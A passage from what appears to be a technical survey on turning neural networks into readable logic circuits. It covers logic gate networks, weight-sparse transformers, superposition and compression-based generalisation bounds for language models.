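| Seven-bit functions | from very simple to random | networks trained separately, and learners with a complexity limit |
| IWLS functions | arithmetic, irregular logic, machine learning | circuits fitted separately to the correct labels |
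| Ghoukasian and Kratsios | random table over 6 to 15 relevant bits | circuits and networks trained separately on the same rows |
| Parity of three bits | two XOR gates | one network at different times |
| Programs from recurrent networks | short algorithms | one program for each network |

A preference for simplicity helped most when the correct function was simple. Every method did badly on very complex seven-bit functions and on random tables over 15 relevant bits, so the tests can't show that simplicity helps on complex functions. Limits that were too strict hurt accuracy even on fairly simple functions.

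None of these tests extracts circuits of several sizes from one trained network and checks each of them on new data. The pruning experiments in *GateWatch* come closest, because each started from a single classifier. In those experiments, average accuracy fell when the circuits shrank to a few gates. The shortened medical rules of Alsowail and colleagues sometimes gained accuracy, as did Snyder and Vishwanath's repaired digit network, but smaller size alone cannot explain either gain.

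A cleaner test would vary only the maximum number of gates, keeping the network, the input bits and the fitting method fixed. For each maximum, it would record how often the circuit and the network disagree on new data, and which is right when they do.

The result may depend on whether the network has memorised errors in its training labels. *An Empirical Investigation Into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning* reports that, in an experiment with noisy labels, a deeper rule network generalised better than shallower ones. The paper suggests that the shallower networks kept extra rules that fitted the noise, but it compares networks trained separately. Testing a shallower network on new examples before and after deleting those rules would show whether they made it generalise worse.

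## What happens as networks grow

The tests in the last section used small networks. A larger network could be harder to turn into a readable circuit because it has more parts, or easier because it can use separate parts for separate tasks. Researchers have studied this by adding gates to logic circuits, removing most of the weights from language models, working out how many functions a layer can compute, and compressing whole language models.

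### Millions of gates for small photographs

A differentiable logic gate network is already a circuit once training ends, so making it larger means adding gates. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Felix Petersen and colleagues, who introduced the design, published a convolutional version in 2024. It applies the same small trees of gates at every position in the image. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the convolutional version reached a test accuracy of 85% with just under 29 million gates. *LILogic Net* (Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis, 2025) gives its best result as 86.29%.

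Checking those 29 million gates at one per second, without a break, would take a person eleven months. The code used earlier to weigh gates against errors needs about 1.6 Gbit to describe the circuit, or 31,000 bits for each of the 50,000 training photographs. A generalisation bound based on that length therefore guarantees nothing, and the only evidence that the circuit generalises is its performance on the test photographs. A code with a repeat instruction would give a shorter description, because the same trees recur across the image.

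The original design connects the gates at random and never changes the connections. Later versions, such as those in *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks* (Kresse, Yu and Lampert, 2025), learn the connections too.

| Circuit for CIFAR-10 | Gates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections (Kresse and colleagues) | 36,000 | 49.8% |
| The same, twice as wide | 72,000 | 51.3% |
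| Learned connections in the first layer (Kresse and colleagues) | 36,000 | 56.1% |
| The same, twice as wide | 72,000 | 57.5% |
| Learned connections (Fojcik and colleagues) | 256,000 | 60.98% |
| Convolutional (Petersen and colleagues) | just under 29 million | 85% |

Learning the first layer's connections raised accuracy about four times as much as doubling the width did. The teams prepared the images differently, so small differences between their results mean little, but higher accuracy clearly takes more gates overall. The task matters at least as much as the method. On handwritten digits, Fojcik and colleagues reached 98.45% with only 8,000 gates.

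### Why extra depth stops helping

Adding layers to a logic gate network often makes it less accurate. Rüttgers and colleagues trace this to the 16 weights in each node, one for each possible gate. Each gate's negation is also among the 16, and the slopes of the two cancel if their weights are equal. With random starting weights, the training signal shrank to about 10⁻³⁴ over 40 layers, so the early layers learned nothing.

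Discretisation causes further losses because it keeps the gate with the largest weight, which is not always the gate the node most resembles. In an example from Rüttgers and colleagues, a node has weight 0.4 on "a", 0.3 on "b" and 0.3 on "a OR b". Discretisation picks "a", although the node's output is closer to "a OR b".

| a | b | Output of the soft node | a | a OR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
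| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The node behaves most like an OR gate, but discretisation turns it into "a" because "a" has the largest weight. Rüttgers and colleagues instead learn the four outputs in the truth table directly and round each one, which gives OR here. This takes four numbers per node rather than 16. A gate with six inputs would take 64 numbers, compared with 2⁶⁴ if every possible gate had its own weight.

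CIFAR-100 has similar photographs in 100 classes. In tests on it with a convolutional network five times the usual depth, the new form was more than 1.3 times as accurate as the old one after discretisation. Before discretisation the two forms were only a few percentage points apart, so most of the difference came from choosing the wrong gates.

Beyond a certain depth, however, adding layers stopped helping the new form too. These networks also remained much more accurate on training photographs than on new ones, and standard remedies for overfitting did not close the gap, so building a network from gates is not enough to make it generalise.

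### Redundant gates

Extra width also brings diminishing returns. In a convolutional logic gate network, the width is the number of different kernels, each of which is a tree of gates. In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared kernels gate by gate and counted the truth-table rows on which matching gates differ. XOR and OR, for example, differ on one row. The average difference between two kernels fell from 3.05 rows at width 128 to 1.86 at width 512, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off.

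Park and colleagues conclude that many of the added kernels are redundant. But their measure is based only on gate types, so two kernels with the same gates count as identical even if they read different pixels. Some of the kernels counted as redundant may therefore be useful.

One remedy is to divide the kernels into groups and add a router, itself made of gates, that selects one group for each image. In the version that uses fewer resources, the groups differ only in their first level of gates. At equal total width, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 68.56% without a router, 69.35% with a random router and 70.28% with a trained one. Adding layers still did not help. A reader would need to follow only one group per image but would also need to understand the router, and nobody has tested whether this makes the network easier to understand.

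If many gates were exact duplicates, a program could delete them without changing any label. Kresse and colleagues tried this on networks with 36,000 gates. They first removed gates whose output is never used, then used a satisfiability solver to find and merge gates in the same layer that compute the same function of the input bits.

| Layers with learned connections | Test accuracy | Gates that something reads | After merging |
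|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 32,058 | 31,897 |
| 2 | 56.6% | 33,575 | 31,774 |
| 3 | 55.6% | 35,514 | 31,436 |

Merging removed between 0.5% and 11% of the gates, so exact duplicates explain little of the circuits' size. A more thorough program might remove more, since this one does not rewrite groups of gates as ABC does and treats the input bits as independent. The bits are dependent because they come from comparing each colour value with ten thresholds, and a value above a high threshold is also above all the lower ones. Some combinations of bits therefore never occur, and treating them as don't-cares could make more gates equivalent.

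Kresse and colleagues also merged gates whose outputs were strongly correlated on the training photographs, which can change the labels the network assigns. This shrank a 9,000-gate network to about 4,500 gates, but the result was only as accurate as a 4,500-gate network trained from scratch. The circuits made from a single trained network became less accurate on new images as they shrank.

The number of gates did not predict overfitting either. In the wider networks, learning the third layer's connections raised accuracy on the training photographs and lowered it on new ones, although the number of gates before pruning stayed the same.

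### Language models with few weights

Another approach keeps the transformer, the usual attention-based design of a language model, but forces most of its weights to be zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

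They then chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest subnetwork that still performs it when every other part is frozen at its average value. The subnetwork had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

Subnetworks from a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those from a dense model that predicted code equally well. If the total number of weights is fixed, making a model sparser shrinks the subnetworks but worsens its predictions. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant shrank the subnetworks and improved the predictions. The wider model still contains more information, because each nonzero weight has more possible positions. Specifying one position takes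 20 bits among a million weights and 30 bits among a billion.

The improvement stalls at tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the subnetworks readable beyond that size, and Barez and colleagues describe the same limit in their survey. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, and Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

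The subnetwork for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One early neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The subnetwork is close to a logic circuit because each signal has only two values that matter.

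The subnetwork that tells nested lists from flat ones is less like logic. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another compares the average with a threshold. A long nested list with two open brackets among 20 tokens averages 0.1, which is lower than the 0.2 for a short flat list with one among five. Gao and colleagues predicted that the full model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

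The explanation thus passed a demanding test, but the average it describes is not a single bit, so a logic circuit would need several bits to represent it and adders to compute it. Gao and colleagues list such signals among the limitations of their method. They also chose the three tasks they interpreted by hand because those tasks looked simple, and each subnetwork took a researcher about a day.

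### Small subnetworks that mislead

A small subnetwork can perform a task without being the part of the model that normally performs it. The 2026 blog post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeats the experiment on three English-language tasks. Sparse models again usually had smaller subnetworks, but further tests cast doubt on whether the models use those subnetworks for the tasks.

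In one test, the search program looked for a subnetwork that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a rule there is no reason to expect the model to have learned. It found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. A subnetwork for the sensible version, which predicts "he" or "she", takes about ten nodes.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people had opposite genders in every sentence used to search for subnetworks, so two rules fit equally well. The first rule takes the gender of the first name, and the second takes the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it mostly relies on the first rule. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found subnetworks that are almost always wrong on such sentences,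 as they would be if they followed the second rule.

The author set deleted nodes to zero, and suspects that setting them to their average would have given more faithful subnetworks, but that choosing "he" or "she" would then have taken about 100 nodes. These results therefore count against the search method more than against sparse training.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid searching for subnetworks and examine one weight at a time:

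1. Delete the weight and note where in a text the model's predictions change.
2. Use a language model to write a short rule that describes those places.
3. On new text, restore the weight only where the rule holds, then only where it does not.
4. Accept the rule if the first version recovers at least 75% of the lost accuracy of prediction and the second at most 25%. The rule may apply to at most half of the text.

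By their strictest measure, this worked for 15.0% of the nonzero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% in a dense model of the same design and 0.4% in a second dense model. Sparse training helps, but most of the sparse models' nonzero weights still have no short description. An accepted rule explains only when a weight matters, not what it does.

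A model can also have many weights but few active neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons per layer but only eight allowed to be active at a time. They used another language model to describe 100 of the neurons and predict from the descriptions which texts activate them. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary network with the same loss and 50% for guessing. With eight active neurons instead of 64, a layer must be about 2.3 times as wide to reach the same loss.

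Korznikov and colleagues also looked for small groups of neurons that reproduce a single prediction. They found groups of at most 50 neurons for 14 of 15 sentences, with a median of 12. These counts leave out the attention layers, and a group that reproduces the prediction for one word in one sentence may not do so for the next.

### More functions than neurons

In ordinary networks, a neuron usually takes part in many functions, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. It lets a layer compute more functions than it has neurons, as long as few inputs are on at once. For example, take four input bits, of which at most two are ever 1, and three neurons:

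- first neuron: ReLU(a + b + c − 1)
- second neuron: ReLU(a + b + d − 1)
- third neuron: ReLU(a + c + d − 1)

Each neuron outputs 1 if two of its own inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Bits equal to 1 | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a, c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a, d | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b, c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b, d | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c, d | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| one or none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

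Every pair produces a different pattern, so the next layer can recover all six ANDs from three neurons. The first output plus the second minus the third is 2 only if a and b are both 1. The first minus the other two is 1 only if b and c are both 1.

A circuit with one AND gate per neuron cannot describe this network. It has only three gates for six functions, and if the first neuron's gate is "a AND b", it misses two of the three pairs that turn the neuron on. Tabulating the neuron's output for every input gives a correct description, "at least two of a, b and c", but the next layer may not use that function. Finding the six ANDs requires looking at patterns across neurons.

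The network also relies on sparse inputs. If a, b and c are all 1, the outputs are 2, 1 and 1. The first minus the other two is then 0, so the network misses "b AND c".

The saving increases with size. Kaarel Hänni and colleagues proved in 2024 that a layer can compute the ANDs of all pairs of m sparse inputs, with small errors, using about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 inputs, this gives 100 neurons for almost 500,000 ANDs, although the ignored factors would raise the number of neurons considerably. They also showed that deep networks of width d can emulate logic circuits of width about d^1.5.

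In the same year, Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved limits on how small a network can be if it computes an arbitrary list of ANDs. The weights must encode which pairs are on the list, and specifying one pair among 1,000 inputs takes 19 bits. A list of n ANDs therefore needs on the order of n log n weights. Since k neurons can have about k² connections to the next k, the network needs on the order of √(n log n) neurons. For a network near this limit, a logic circuit for the same ANDs would take about as many bits to write down as the weights, and it would have many more gates than the network has neurons.

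In 2025, Adler, Dan Alistarh and Shavit showed how to read such formulas from the signs of the weights. In the example, a has a positive weight in all three neurons and b in the first two, and the two neurons they share are the ones that turn on for "a AND b". Using such patterns, the researchers fully explained several small trained networks without running them on any input. These networks all computed Boolean functions, which are much tidier than language.

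Language models show signs of the same mixing. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate one of their sparse layers, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's specialised neurons. In another example, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Transformer Circuits Thread, rewrites a one-layer model as direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other connections normally outweigh it, so it would be a mistake to read the largest connections as the model's rules.

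The rewriting turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. Deleting the least effective 70% lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 1%, and deleting 85% lowers it by about 10%. Even after the larger cut, about 50 million connections remain, 17 times the original number of parameters, though each connection may be easier to understand on its own.

### Compression bounds for language models

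Bounds based on description length were empty for the tweet circuits, but language models have much more training data per bit of description. Suppose a model has N parameters, stored at four bits each, and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. Its description then takes 0.2 bits per token, whatever N is. At that ratio, the earlier formula for circuits that make training errors limits the gap between training error and error on new data to about 26 percentage points. The tokens of a text are not independent, so real bounds need a different formula, but the ratio of bits to data matters in a similar way.

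Sanae Lotfi and colleagues published the first informative generalisation bounds for large language models in 2024, covering models with up to nearly a billion parameters. They restricted the weights to a family that a few numbers can describe, then rounded those numbers. Larger models were easier to compress and had tighter bounds. Later that year, they extended the method to Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 by treating tokens, rather than documents, as the data points. This gave them many more data points, so they needed much less compression.

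Marc Finzi and colleagues explained in 2025 why the bounds improve with size. Their bound depends on the number of parameters per token, on how much the loss varies between tokens, and on how much rounding the weights to a fixed number of bits harms the predictions. If developers increase the training text in step with the model, the number of parameters per token stays constant. The other two quantities fall as models grow, so the bound tightens.

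This is the best evidence that large networks can have short descriptions relative to their training data, and that those descriptions generalise. But the descriptions are lists of rounded weights, and at four bits per weight, the list for the 70-billion-parameter model is 280 billion bits long, too many for a person to read.

Converting the weights into gates would make the description even longer. The digit networks that Chatterjee and Mishchenko compiled needed at least 100 gates per parameter, mostly for arithmetic. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would need about 7 trillion gates to process each token. The list of weights is shorter because it leaves out the instructions for multiplying, which the reader or computer must already have.

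### How far readable descriptions reach

No published work has turned a large language model into logic that a person can follow. The closest attempts either describe a whole small model without gates or use gates for a narrow task. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model and used the components to change by hand how it predicts emotions, but these components are pieces of weight matrices, and a person still has to interpret what each one does. The circuits for DistilGPT2 and BERT consist mostly of rules and tables, but they only choose among four emotions and often give different answers from their networks.

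Size alone may not be the obstacle, since deeper networks did not need more complex circuits on the easier datasets in Snyder and Vishwanath's experiments. Predicting text is a much more complex task, so even an ideal circuit for it would have to contain many facts and rules. Wider networks also present another difficulty, because Méloux and colleagues found that the number of equally good explanations grows rapidly with width.

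Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour, even if it keeps working. They also think capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description. They propose studying less of the model at a time, by training a sparse model to imitate a dense one only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as requests the dense model should refuse. Linear maps would translate between the two models' internal signals.

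Their first trials with such maps used small four-layer models. They changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated that change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a signal for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect.
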